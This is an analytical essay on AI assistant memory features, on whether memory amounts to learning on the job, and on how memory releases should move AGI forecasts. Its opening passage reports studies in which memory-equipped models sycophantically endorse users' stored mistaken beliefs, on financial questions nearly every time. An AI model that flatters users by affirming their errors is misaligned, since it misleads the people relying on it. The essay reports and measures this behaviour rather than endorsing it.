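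ChatGPT's 2025 list of recent chats left out the assistant's replies. This kept errors in old replies from spreading to new chats, but it also kept out corrections. Bensal and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT's own memory, so it is unknown whether leaving out the replies made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

Memory helped when the user had been right. On questions that the models had first got wrong, notes from a well-informed user led them to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases and 38% to 43% of science cases. Reliance on stored beliefs produces both this benefit and the errors that follow when the user is wrong, so instructing the models to rely on them less would lose some of the benefit. Bensal and colleagues had more success when they included the assistant's side of the conversation and when they summarised the whole exchange.

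The measured rate of sycophancy varies widely between tests. In *PersistBench* (2026), most models endorsed stored beliefs nearly every time, and the average failure rate on financial questions was 98.6%. On the science questions above, GPT-5.2 failed less than 4% of the time. Neither figure is an estimate of how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary chats. But switching memory off also substantially reduced failures in *PersistBench*, so the evidence that memory increases sycophancy is stronger than the evidence for how much.

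### Remembering a user and improving at a job

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes declarative memory, which holds facts, from procedural memory, which holds knowledge of how to do a task, including what went wrong last time. An assistant could recall every fact about a user and still make the same mistake in each month's accounts. OpenAI's three tests and LongMemEval mostly measure declarative memory.

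Ai and colleagues tested the second by giving systems practice tasks, having a language model play a user who commented on the results, and then scoring the systems on separate tasks. They concluded that existing memory systems were poor at using feedback to improve. But their main experiments used a model with 8 billion weights, and a much stronger model might draw better lessons from the same comments.

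Results with stronger models are mixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave models 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, four times each. The models' weights stayed fixed, but after each attempt the models could write a rule for next time. When Mistral Large was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times its rate without memory. When it was shown the correct solution after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times the rate without memory. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with the correct solutions.

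The gains are large, but the models repeated the same 97 tasks, so recalling a stored answer would count as learning. The authors also work for the company that makes the memory system. Perhaps most tellingly, giving a model the solution often didn't help. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. After receiving the correct steps for its failures, it solved 22 of those 84 at least once and never solved the other 62.

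In other tests, some memory methods made performance worse. *XferAgent* (2026) compares several ways of reusing experience on 301 research questions with GPT-5.6 Luna. The proposed method solved 52.2%, against 48.2% without memory, but all the rival methods did worse than no memory. The best rival solved only two fewer questions than the model did without memory, a difference that could easily be chance. *Evo-Memory* (2025) found that simple systems got notably worse when they stored failed attempts along with successful ones, presumably because they later retrieved bad examples.

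*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses tasks closer to real work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 jobs, each with five linked assignments, in fields such as finance, law and chip design. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. It can keep notes and procedures throughout, but its weights don't change. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise each failed attempt once after feedback. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 jobs.

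Those scores measure working and learning together. Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 103 jobs (86%). Among the jobs still running at each later assignment, it passed the second in 68 (66%), the third in 47 (69%), the fourth in 40 (85%) and the fifth in 28 (70%). After the drop at the second assignment, the pass rate did not decline steadily, although later assignments had more requirements. Experience may have helped, or mostly easier jobs may have been left by then.

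The software that manages an agent's tools and notes also made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. Better memory may explain some of that gap, but the two programs differ in many other ways.

### How to measure learning from experience

*Continual Learning Exam* suggests clearing the agent's memory before each job and keeping everything else the same, but doesn't run this comparison. It would isolate the effect of what the agent had carried over from earlier jobs. Combined with the separate test tasks in *MemoryBench*, this gives most of the design for an experiment on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

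Suppose an assistant has to process expense claims for an invented building firm. The firm has its own rules, which the assistant can't know from training, and its managers have habits that nobody has written down. The assistant handles 60 claims in separate chats. After each claim, a reviewer tells it what it got wrong but doesn't list the rules.

One group of accounts has memory switched on. A second group handles the same claims and gets the same kind of feedback, but the researchers clear its memory after every claim. Both groups have the same limits on time and attempts. They also use the same model on the same days, since companies change their models without much notice. For ChatGPT, the researchers would also have to leave enough time between claims for dreaming to update the profile.

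Both groups then process new claims. These require the same skills, but none can have the same answer as a practice claim. The assistants get no feedback at this stage, and the researchers restore the memory to its earlier state after each claim so that the test itself doesn't teach them anything. The effect of memory is then a subtraction:

effect of memory = score with memory − score with memory cleared

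If the scores were 52% with memory and 40% without it, memory would have added 12 percentage points. The experiment would need about 270 test claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) used only 15 examples per model, in sequences of three tasks, so it can show that feedback sometimes helps but not how much.

A third group would start with a written manual of the firm's rules and no practice. If this group did as well as the group with memory, the assistant would have learned from practice roughly what a new clerk could learn by reading the manual. That would be useful, but it would be less than what a cook learns who makes better vegetarian food after a year in the household.

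The researchers should also repeat the test after 10, 30 and 60 practice claims. If the score jumped early and then stayed level, that would suggest the assistant had noted the main rules and stopped improving, while a score that kept rising after the rules were in its notes would be better evidence of growing skill. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to extend the test, with 382 workplace tasks that check whether a procedure learned in one professional role also helps in another. A few unrelated tasks, such as drafting a letter to a supplier, would show whether the accumulated notes about expenses had made the assistant worse at anything else.

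## What commentators concluded about learning on the job

When ChatGPT began to draw on past chats in April 2025, Altman talked mostly about where the feature might lead. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025), he posted that morning that he was too excited about the launch to sleep. After the announcement, he wrote that future systems would get to know people over their lives and become "extremely useful and personalized". In OpenAI's more modest demonstration, a user asked what they had talked about that weekend, and ChatGPT listed the topics day by day. An assistant could get to know someone in this way without learning to do a job.

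Google made a bolder claim in January 2026, calling Personal Intelligence a significant step towards AGI. Venkatachary wrote this at the end of his document, where he also described the feature as the technical foundation for more personalised agents. He planned further research on adding more personal data securely, retrieving it better, making better use of long contexts, and improving the models for personalisation. This research would help Gemini use what it knows about a user, but none of it is aimed at making Gemini better at a task by doing it. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires learning from experience therefore has little reason to accept Google's description.

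### Early verdicts on ChatGPT's memory

Gwern saw the April 2025 release as a large real-world test of how much simple personalisation could help a language model. He thought ChatGPT's older list of saved facts had never made much difference, but he had some reason to hope for more this time because he got a lot out of a similar feature in Midjourney, an image generator.

Some weeks later, in the discussion under Herd's post, he said that the new memory had not made a big impact either. People had enjoyed asking ChatGPT to describe them, but once the novelty wore off, he noticed no clear large benefit. He assumed the feature was helping in the background, and he also saw some drawbacks.

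Roche, the commenter who had found ChatGPT more intelligent as its memory filled up, was more favourable. He had since moved to Claude and Mistral's Le Chat, and missed having a memory file like ChatGPT's. But switching had changed both the model and the memory, so he couldn't easily tell how much of the difference came from each.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, also liked the feature, writing in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that ChatGPT's memory had become far better for him. He expected that the way models pick up context would start to seem magical as they became more powerful over the next 18 months. He was answering an essay from June 2025, and Transformer quoted his answer in January 2026, so the 18 months end between December 2026 and July 2027.

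These are three people's impressions of how useful the 2025 versions were. OpenAI added a proper search of past chats in January 2026 and greatly revised the profile in June, so Gwern's verdict doesn't apply to ChatGPT's current memory features.

### Patel's argument from practice

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made a more general argument in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. The essay doesn't mention ChatGPT's upgrade, which came less than two months earlier, but his objection applies to any feature that works by giving a model text to read.

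Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to build language model tools for his podcast. He wanted them to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. He thought that was impressive, but they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked. With a model, he could only keep changing the system prompt, which hardly helped.

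He compares this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but no student gets to practise, however good the notes become.

Transformer similarly compared Claude's memory to that of Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and so tattoos clues on his body. He can look up what he has found out, but he can do nothing else with it.

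Patel accepts that models learn something within a conversation. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, and he rewrote them. Its suggestions for the next paragraph began to match what he wanted, but that improvement was lost when the session ended.

Patel had seen session summaries fail to solve this in Claude Code, which condenses long sessions. He and Claude would work out a change that made a program faster, but Claude would often undo it once the session was condensed, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

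Patel has two complaints about notes: summaries lose information, which better engineering might fix, and much of what a worker learns is hard to put into words at all. He expects the second problem to be bigger outside programming, because most programming work is already text.

He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He also gave even odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His example is an AI video editor that, after six months of working for him, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

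### Whether notes can replace practice

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Patel had given up on text too early. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz suggested collecting examples of the rewriting that had taught the model Patel's style and putting them in the context window at the start of each session.

This answers the complaint about words well, because nobody has to describe a style if the model can read examples of it. If Patel saved 100 bad drafts and his 100 rewrites, each 150 words long, they would total 30,000 words, or roughly 40,000 tokens, which is 4% of a 1-million-token window. Claude's chat search might find some of them without his help. A profile that said only "prefers a conversational style" would omit most of what the examples show.

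For the programming problem, Zvi suggested writing the reason for a change into the code, as programmers do for their colleagues. He wasn't sure this worked yet, and someone would still have to know which reasons were worth recording.

His answer to the saxophone example is less convincing. He says that with enough time and the right equipment he could write a program that made a robot play the instrument essentially perfectly. But this approach works only when someone can specify the result in advance, and Patel's editors improved by learning what the result should be.

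Zvi thinks memory and small adapters can handle the preferences Patel complains about, but he concedes that they don't "enable radical changes" and that nobody has solved continual learning yet.

Lambert rejects the comparison with people. He likens engineers who build language models to aircraft designers who already have the Wright brothers' aeroplane and are trying to turn it into a modern airliner as fast as they can, rather than still copying birds. He writes that language models will learn continually, but not in the way humans do. If developers keep scaling up their systems, he expects the result to be indistinguishable from human learning, without a separate breakthrough.

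He borrows a question that the AI researcher François Chollet put to Patel about how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. There may be no difference over an afternoon, but over six months the difference is whether the adaptation lasts beyond the session and builds on what came before, which is what memory features are supposed to provide.

The tests at the simulated bank and in *Continual Learning Exam* only partly support Lambert's prediction. Notes helped at the bank, but his prediction depends on notes helping more as models get stronger, and neither test shows whether they do.

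The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that more context would be enough. In the discussion under his *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he argues that a system drawing conclusions from evidence is limited to the hypotheses it can consider. If the right idea lies far outside that range, a larger context window with a longer record of what has happened won't help the system reach it.

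Byrnes's objection is strongest for work that requires new ideas, such as founding a branch of mathematics. It is weaker for a clerk learning a firm's expense rules, because a model trained on a vast body of writing can easily consider the possibility that receipts over £50 need a signature. Patel's video editor falls between the two.

Khemani goes further than Lambert and says that assistants with a profile are already learning continually. He describes a loop in which the profile shapes new conversations, which then revise the profile. Past conversations therefore change how the system as a whole behaves from one month to the next, even though the weights stay the same.

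This is a fair description of ChatGPT and Claude, and it's enough to meet Altman's hope for systems that get to know people. It falls short of Patel's standard, partly because space is limited. Khemani's six-page profile had to cover his whole life. A video editor fitting six months of experience into six pages would have one page per month, even if every page were about editing.

Khemani leaves open whether the loop will eventually move into the weights for ordinary consumers, what data a personal model would start from, and who would pay for it.

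By the summer of 2026, many researchers approached the problem as he does. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing what is in the context window.

### How much depends on learning on the job

Even if Patel is right about notes, he could be overrating how much the lack of on-the-job learning matters. Zvi thinks that language models would transform the economy even if they stayed at roughly their mid-2025 level and never learned on the job, because companies would reorganise their work around what the models could do. Patel estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped completely. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress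 stalled.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as a transformation. Even half of Patel's upper limit would mean the loss of one office job in eight. Most people would call that a transformation, but Patel doesn't because seven in eight jobs would remain.

Commentators disagree more substantially about the cost of teaching an AI each part of a job. Zvi points out that people are expensive to train too. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several more years of residency, and hospitals need a subsidy to employ residents. Hardly any company has put comparable effort into preparing an AI for one role, but Zvi expects companies to start as the returns become clearer.

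Patel answered this kind of argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he describes a dinner with a biologist who spent part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worth the trouble, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks that call for judgement, some of which change from one day to the next. In his view, she is valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

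To illustrate with invented figures, if a job contains 100 small local tasks and training a model for each costs $5,000, the total is $500,000, more than most salaries. If the AI could run the training itself for $50 a task, the total would be $5,000.

In a reply to Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought something like the cheaper version was possible. He suspected that a simple automated training loop would already solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had turned one into an easy product. He had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. He argued that people probably learn at work in a similar way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting.

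According to Greenblatt, AI judges its own work less reliably than people do and learns less from each attempt. Patel's editor may see one clip flop and work out why, while a model might need thousands of clips. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. In late 2026 Trajectory and Engram were selling something close to his training loop, but their customers were organisations, and people still decided what the models should learn.

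He also doubted that weakness at learning was what held AI back in most jobs. He wrote that models in mid-2025 failed at programming tasks that took people three hours mainly because the models got confused or worked poorly on their own. Herd had reached a similar view in April 2025. Memory systems for agents already existed, but developers had to decide what to store in them because the agents weren't competent enough to direct their own learning. Herd expected even limited memory to become useful as the agents improved, without any breakthrough in memory itself.

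That prediction has held up fairly well. By the summer of 2026, Claude was choosing and revising its own memory entries during conversations. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes the kind of improvement Herd had in mind. In its test, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples in the context window, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. Since both models received the same note, Claude's better result came from the model itself.

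Herd still thinks memory matters a great deal. He asks readers to imagine a knowledgeable office worker who can't form new memories. She could do simple tasks from written instructions, but her manager would have to anticipate every odd case and keep expanding the instructions. An ordinary employee would need only a hint, such as a warning that people tend to swap two fields. Herd reports that developers found instructing agents maddening in the same way.

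Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to a different weakness when he told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. If he's right, a perfect record of last month's work would help an AI less than it would help a person.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with much of Patel's June essay but expected AI to learn on the job sooner. He gave even odds that it would do so by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel, because he expected AI to be doing much of the work of AI research by then. Advances that seemed to belong in 2032 would therefore come within months. *AI 2027* starts with a clumsy version of learning on the job, in which developers fine-tune a model on new data every week and later every day, before anyone finds a more elegant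 method.

In December Patel called this kind of reasoning "super implausible", because it assumes that an automated researcher that can't learn as well as a child will solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. A reader replied that the automated researcher wouldn't need to be a genius. It would only have to write code and analyse experiments fast enough to fit the remaining 5 to 15 years of ordinary research into 1 to 3.

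The same reader suggested that a large group of agents could learn quickly even if each one learned slowly. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to master a skill, and 20,000 copies are at work. If the company can pool the copies' experience, they gather enough of it 20 times faster than one person would. This works for skills that many copies can practise at once but not, as the reader noted, for winning a war. Patel expects pooled learning to be enormously important eventually, but adds that the returns would diminish, because the second thousand AI consultants would mostly run into what the first thousand had already seen.

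The biggest difference between ChatGPT's memory and what these writers have in mind is that ChatGPT's memory doesn't pool what it learns across users. A profile serves only the person it describes, so if ChatGPT learns from one accountant's corrections, her profile doesn't help other accountants.

### Memory in definitions of AGI

In September 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson, as quoted by the software developer Manton Reece, defined AGI as AI that learns continuously and said that current language models don't do this. Reece accepted the definition but thought that memory had become so good that it was "almost indistinguishable from learning".

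Reece's evidence was a folder on his computer where Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, keeps notes on its work in small text files. The files totaled 7 megabytes, or 1.75 million tokens at about four bytes per token. That is over 400 times the length of Khemani's ChatGPT profile and more than Gemini 3's context window could hold, so the agent can use only some of the notes at a time. Reece added that the folder didn't include ChatGPT's dreaming or its record of what he did on his computer.

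He was impressed by how much Codex knew. But Patel had always accepted that a model could have a lot of information about a user or a project. He doubted that it would get better at the work. A programmer who doesn't have to explain his project again each morning could easily mistake the model's knowledge for improvement. The experiment with expense claims in the previous section would help to distinguish the two.

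Thompson and Reece may also be talking about different things. Thompson's remark is about the models themselves, while Reece describes a model together with its folder of notes, which changes every day. Khemani's loop would count as learning in Reece's sense but not in Thompson's.

Other definitions were stricter. In an interview published by Snorkel AI, a company that sells data for training AI, a researcher who had built a test of continual learning defined the subject as teaching models to update themselves stably over long periods, using as few examples as people need. A folder of notes might help a model update stably, but nobody has shown that it lets a model learn from as few examples as a person does.

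In *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each and scored GPT-5 at 57% overall. One of the ten was storing new long-term memories, for which they gave GPT-5 zero, the same as GPT-4. They did so even though ChatGPT had by then been saving notes about its users for over a year and writing profiles of them for six months.

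"A Definition of AGI" doesn't count retrieval, or searching an outside database, as a substitute for memory that grows with experience. It calls using a strength to cover a weakness a "capability contortion" and gives retrieval as an example, arguing that it hides the lack of such memory.

These choices greatly affect how someone interprets a memory release. By Thompson's definition, a system that truly learned continuously would be AGI even if it lacked other abilities. Full marks for storing memories would have raised GPT-5's score from 57% to 67% on the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues. Anyone who agrees with Reece must conclude from a folder of text files that AGI had almost arrived by September 2026.

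### The forecasts for 2026

Anthropic's leaders were more optimistic than Patel. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Their access to unpublished research is a reason to take them seriously, but their employer benefits when people expect rapid progress. Transformer, which reported both remarks, doesn't describe Amodei's evidence.

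Some outsiders shared their optimism. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a January 2026 post on LessWrong, observes that models have two superhuman memories, the weights and the context window, but no way to move information from the context window into the weights. It argues that recent research into updating the weights could shorten the route to AGI if those methods scale and no other large obstacle appears. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five major papers from a solution, but he also expected AGI to take about a decade. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison quotes him comparing agents to interns one might hire and saying that they could not yet do an intern's work.

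At the start of December 2026, little public evidence supported Douglas's forecast, which had a month left. In May, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) described a growing sense that continual learning was one of the areas where people were furthest ahead of AI. Jessy Lin of Engram said the field was waiting for proof, and November's self-editing model didn't supply it.

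Douglas's prediction is open to interpretation because "satisfying" is vague. He presumably meant more than a profile that updates itself, since ChatGPT already had one in April 2025, before he made the prediction. Anthropic could have a solution it hasn't released, but nobody outside the company can judge whether it is satisfying.

Patel's forecast for the same year was easier to meet. In December 2025 he predicted that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. He expected human-level learning to take another 5 to 10 years after that. He compared this to GPT-3, which showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its context window. That was a breakthrough, but researchers were still improving on it years later.

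OpenAI came close to Patel's description in June 2026, when it wrote that memory helps ChatGPT "learn your preferences, projects, and constraints". But OpenAI called the feature memory, and the things it said ChatGPT learns are facts about the user. Engram's founders did use the term continual learning, and their product changes the model's weights, so it is closer to the broken early version that Patel had said would come before true continual learning. Engram's first customers were in business software, so few users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have noticed it.

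## How much a memory release should move a forecast

Patel expected a product called continual learning to arrive years before human-level learning, so anyone who shared that expectation would have learned little from its release. An event should change a forecast only to the extent that it was more likely under one view of the future than under another. Forecasters express that difference as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

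### An illustrative example

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that by the end of 2032, the year for which Patel gave even odds, AI will learn jobs as people do. Then the leading chat assistants get memory. She thinks this had a 95% chance if AI is on course to learn jobs by 2032. If it isn't, she thinks the chance was still 90%, because a company can sell notes and search without solving the harder problem of making AI learn a job as a person does.

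Imagine 1,000 possible futures. AI learns jobs by 2032 in 300 of them, and 285 of those include memory releases. It doesn't in the other 700, but 630 of those include memory releases too. Once the releases have happened, she can rule out the futures without them:

285 ÷ (285 + 630) = 31%

The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Multiplying her original odds by it gives the same answer:

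odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Her odds were 30 to 70, or 0.43, and they rise to 0.45, which is a probability of 31%.

Now suppose she sees something else, again starting from 30%. Researchers run the experiment with expense claims and show that an assistant with memory gets better at the work and stays better. She thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing this by now if AI will learn jobs by 2032, and a 10% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 6, and her estimate rises much further:

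180 ÷ (180 + 70) = 72%

In the first result, the memory releases added 1.1 percentage points to her probability. If that probability rises by five points for each extra year she allows, the increase makes it reach 30% a little under three months earlier.

She would have learned more if the companies had released nothing. Only 85 of the 1,000 futures have no memory releases, and AI learns jobs in 15 of those, so her estimate would have dropped to 18%.

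### When a release should count for more

The first update is small because of the 90%, and experts' views from 2025 make a high figure reasonable. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 members of a standing panel of AI experts forecast what share of the panel would call each of seven weaknesses serious at the end of 2030. The median forecast was lowest for long-term memory, at 20%, and highest for metacognition, which includes a system's awareness of what it doesn't know, at 55%.

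In their written reasons, panellists discussed metacognition together with continual learning, and many called it the core unsolved limitation. They mostly agreed that the memory problem was solvable, but disagreed about how soon and how completely. Anyone who held this view should have expected memory products whether or not AI was about to learn on the job. The middle half of the forecasts for memory ran from 10% to 40%, though, and some panellists doubted that retrieval would let an AI work for years as a human expert does.

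A forecaster who had thought memory products infeasible or uneconomic should update more. Perhaps she believed that no company could afford to remember years of chats for hundreds of millions of mostly non-paying users unless AI was improving fast enough to bring real learning. She might then have given the releases a 50% chance, rather than 90%, in futures where AI doesn't learn jobs by 2032. With the other numbers unchanged, her estimate of the chance that AI does learn jobs by then would rise from 30% to 45%.

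A surprising release isn't enough by itself to change the forecast. If she had expected memory to be unaffordable, and had given the releases a 20% chance whether or not AI would learn jobs, the likelihood ratio would be 1. She should then change her mind about the cost of memory but keep her forecast at 30%.

Each later release should also have a ratio even closer to 1 than 1.06, because many releases repeat an existing feature, and once ChatGPT had memory, similar features in Claude and Gemini were likely in any future. Multiplying her odds by 1.06 for each of the 21 rows in the table of releases at the start would overstate the evidence, taking her from 30% to about 57%.

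The 72% also needs checking. If the assistant improved only because it had written down the firm's rules, that result would be fairly likely even in a future where AI never learns a job properly. Raising the probability of the result in that future from 10% to 30% cuts the final estimate from 72% to 46%. This is why the experiment includes a group that starts with a written manual.

### Release dates and capability dates

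The technique behind a memory feature can be years older than the feature, so the release date is a poor guide to when AI became able to remember. Researchers named retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, and in April 2025 Herd counted it among the memory systems available for agents. A forecaster who dated the technique by the release of ChatGPT's search tool in January 2026 would be more than five years late.

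Cost explains some of the delay. OpenAI brought dreaming to free users only after the fivefold cut in the computing power it needed, although paying users had had a version for over a year. Release dates also vary by location. Gemini's recall of past chats reached Europe about eight months after it launched elsewhere, even though the model was equally capable in both places. European privacy law was probably part of the reason.

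Competition can lead a company to release a feature sooner. Anthropic introduced Claude's profiles a month after its spokesperson said Claude would not build them, and the technique is very unlikely to have first become possible during that month. Anthropic may have been planning the feature all along, but ChatGPT had offered something similar since April, which gave Anthropic a reason to hurry.

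A release can also come before the feature works well, as OpenAI's later test scores for the 2024 saved memories showed.

Outside evidence about the technique would be a better guide than a launch date. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on expert interviews, a literature review and a workshop. It proposes watching methods that let models adapt their own weights to new knowledge, especially once these move from laboratory demonstrations into real use. By that standard, Engram's product is more relevant than a new version of ChatGPT's profile. The institute also thinks that better use of the context window could help AI adapt to a job, so it doesn't dismiss text-based memory.

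Some forecasters try to date AGI by listing what AI still lacks and estimating how fast each gap is closing. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* takes this approach, using the ten-part score on which GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. The models came out 29 months apart, in March 2023 and August 2025, so a straight line through their scores would reach 100% in early 2029.

But because both models scored zero for storing new memories, the line could not pass 90% unless that score began to rise, and nobody can estimate a rate of progress from two zeros. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the same scoring system, concludes that this gap makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive. The launch of a memory feature that the scale doesn't count does not help estimate the missing rate.

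### How ordinary memory could still speed things up

A forecaster could accept all this and still think memory brings transformative AI closer, because cheap, widely used memory might help indirectly.

Memory would most directly benefit agents. Herd points out that people rely on remembering particular events to organise large jobs, since one part often depends on how another turned out. An agent that forgets which parts it has finished will struggle with a long job even if it can do each part. Memory would also save it from solving the same problem repeatedly, which uses computing power and risks failure each time.

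A reader of Herd's post went further and argued that memory was probably the only thing preventing AI from working as a "drop-in" remote employee. He meant lasting learning, and he thought that what models pick up from the context window was far too weak to matter. On his view, a new ChatGPT profile supplies almost none of what is missing.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, offers a way to estimate the size of such an effect. They forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Their simplest method uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers, and assumes that the added speed (uplift minus one) grows exponentially.

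Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the added speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The added speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If, for illustration, better memory for agents raised today's uplift from 2 to 2.1, the wait would shrink by about three weeks. If memory instead made progress faster, so that the added speed doubled every 4.5 months, the wait would shrink by about two months. A lasting change in the rate of progress would matter more than a one-off improvement, but either effect would be small compared with the disagreements between forecasters.

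Memory could also supply training data. Someone who returns a week later to tell an assistant that its bread recipe failed provides a result that a single chat would not contain. If the company trains on such exchanges, later models might give better advice. Lifland thinks a shortage of data could slow progress somewhat where AI-generated data is hard to rely on, so such real outcomes could be valuable. There is no public evidence yet of how much memory contributes.

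A more useful product should also attract more customers, whose money pays for larger models. The AI Futures Project also uses revenue to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. Its forecasters expect the leading company's revenue to grow by a factor of 5 to 7 a year at the current rate. At that rate, a 10% increase would put revenue about three weeks ahead. But revenue could mislead a forecaster about AI's abilities here, because people may pay for an assistant that remembers them even if it is no better at the work they give it. The three forecasters acknowledge that revenue depends on more than what AI can do.

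### What the forecasters did

The forecasting website Metaculus combines predictions from many users. Its best-known question about general AI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single system to pass several tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. None of the tests involves remembering a user. The table shows the median forecast on five dates.

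| Date | Median forecast | Main memory releases since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 Feb 2025 | 21 Oct 2027 | — |
| 18 Jul 2025 | 2 May 2027 | ChatGPT's reference to past chats |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 | Claude's chat search, Gemini's personal context |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Claude's memory |
| 26 Jul 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | ChatGPT's chat search, Personal Intelligence, the new dreaming system, Claude's redesign |

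The median date moved more than five months earlier around the time of ChatGPT's April 2025 update, and 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, when the companies released far more. Neither change shows what the forecasters thought of memory. OpenAI also released o3, a model with much stronger reasoning, six days after the April update. By July, Metaculus had 140 more people forecasting on the question than in February, and the newcomers may have been more optimistic.

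The passage of time alone could explain all of the later move. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that such a system would arrive before 9 January 2026. When that date passed without one, they had to spread that 25% over later dates. That would put the median at the point 62.5% of the way through the old forecast, somewhere between April 2027 and June 2030. The July 2026 median falls inside that range.

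Metaculus users can also suggest and vote on factors that would change the date. At the end of October 2025, the question (Anthony, 2020) listed five, none of which concerned memory. The two with the most votes were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, so the list is a poor guide to anyone's reasoning.

The forecast date for Metaculus's stricter question about general AI hardly moved, going from July 2032 in February 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy kept by the reference site Longterm Wiki. The companies made nine of the listed memory releases over those 13 months.

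The AI Futures Project's revisions are more informative because it explains them. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They relied mainly on data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a skilled person would need for the programming tasks AI can complete. Both had estimated that this time doubles every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimates 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

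Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, and he shortened the task length to one year. Both forecasters cited the rapid growth of programming agents, with Claude Code's annualized revenue above $2.5 billion by early February, but neither mentioned assistant memory.

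In August they changed their method much more than their dates. They added the forecasts based on uplift and revenue, found that these roughly agreed with the one based on METR's measurements, and brought their dates forward slightly. They also judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. They again didn't mention assistant memory.

A forecast can account for memory without mentioning it. If memory helps an agent write software, the programmers using it work faster, and the uplift estimate already includes that gain. A forecaster who also moved the forecast date because of a memory release would count the same improvement twice. But Herd suspects that METR's tasks may happen to need little memory. If he's right, forecasts based on those tasks could miss both the harm from lacking memory and the benefit of improving it.

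When a reader asked whether Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, had affected the August forecast, one of the forecasters said it had not, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* already assumed that more powerful models would arrive every few months. A memory feature that the forecasters also expected would give them even less reason to change a date.

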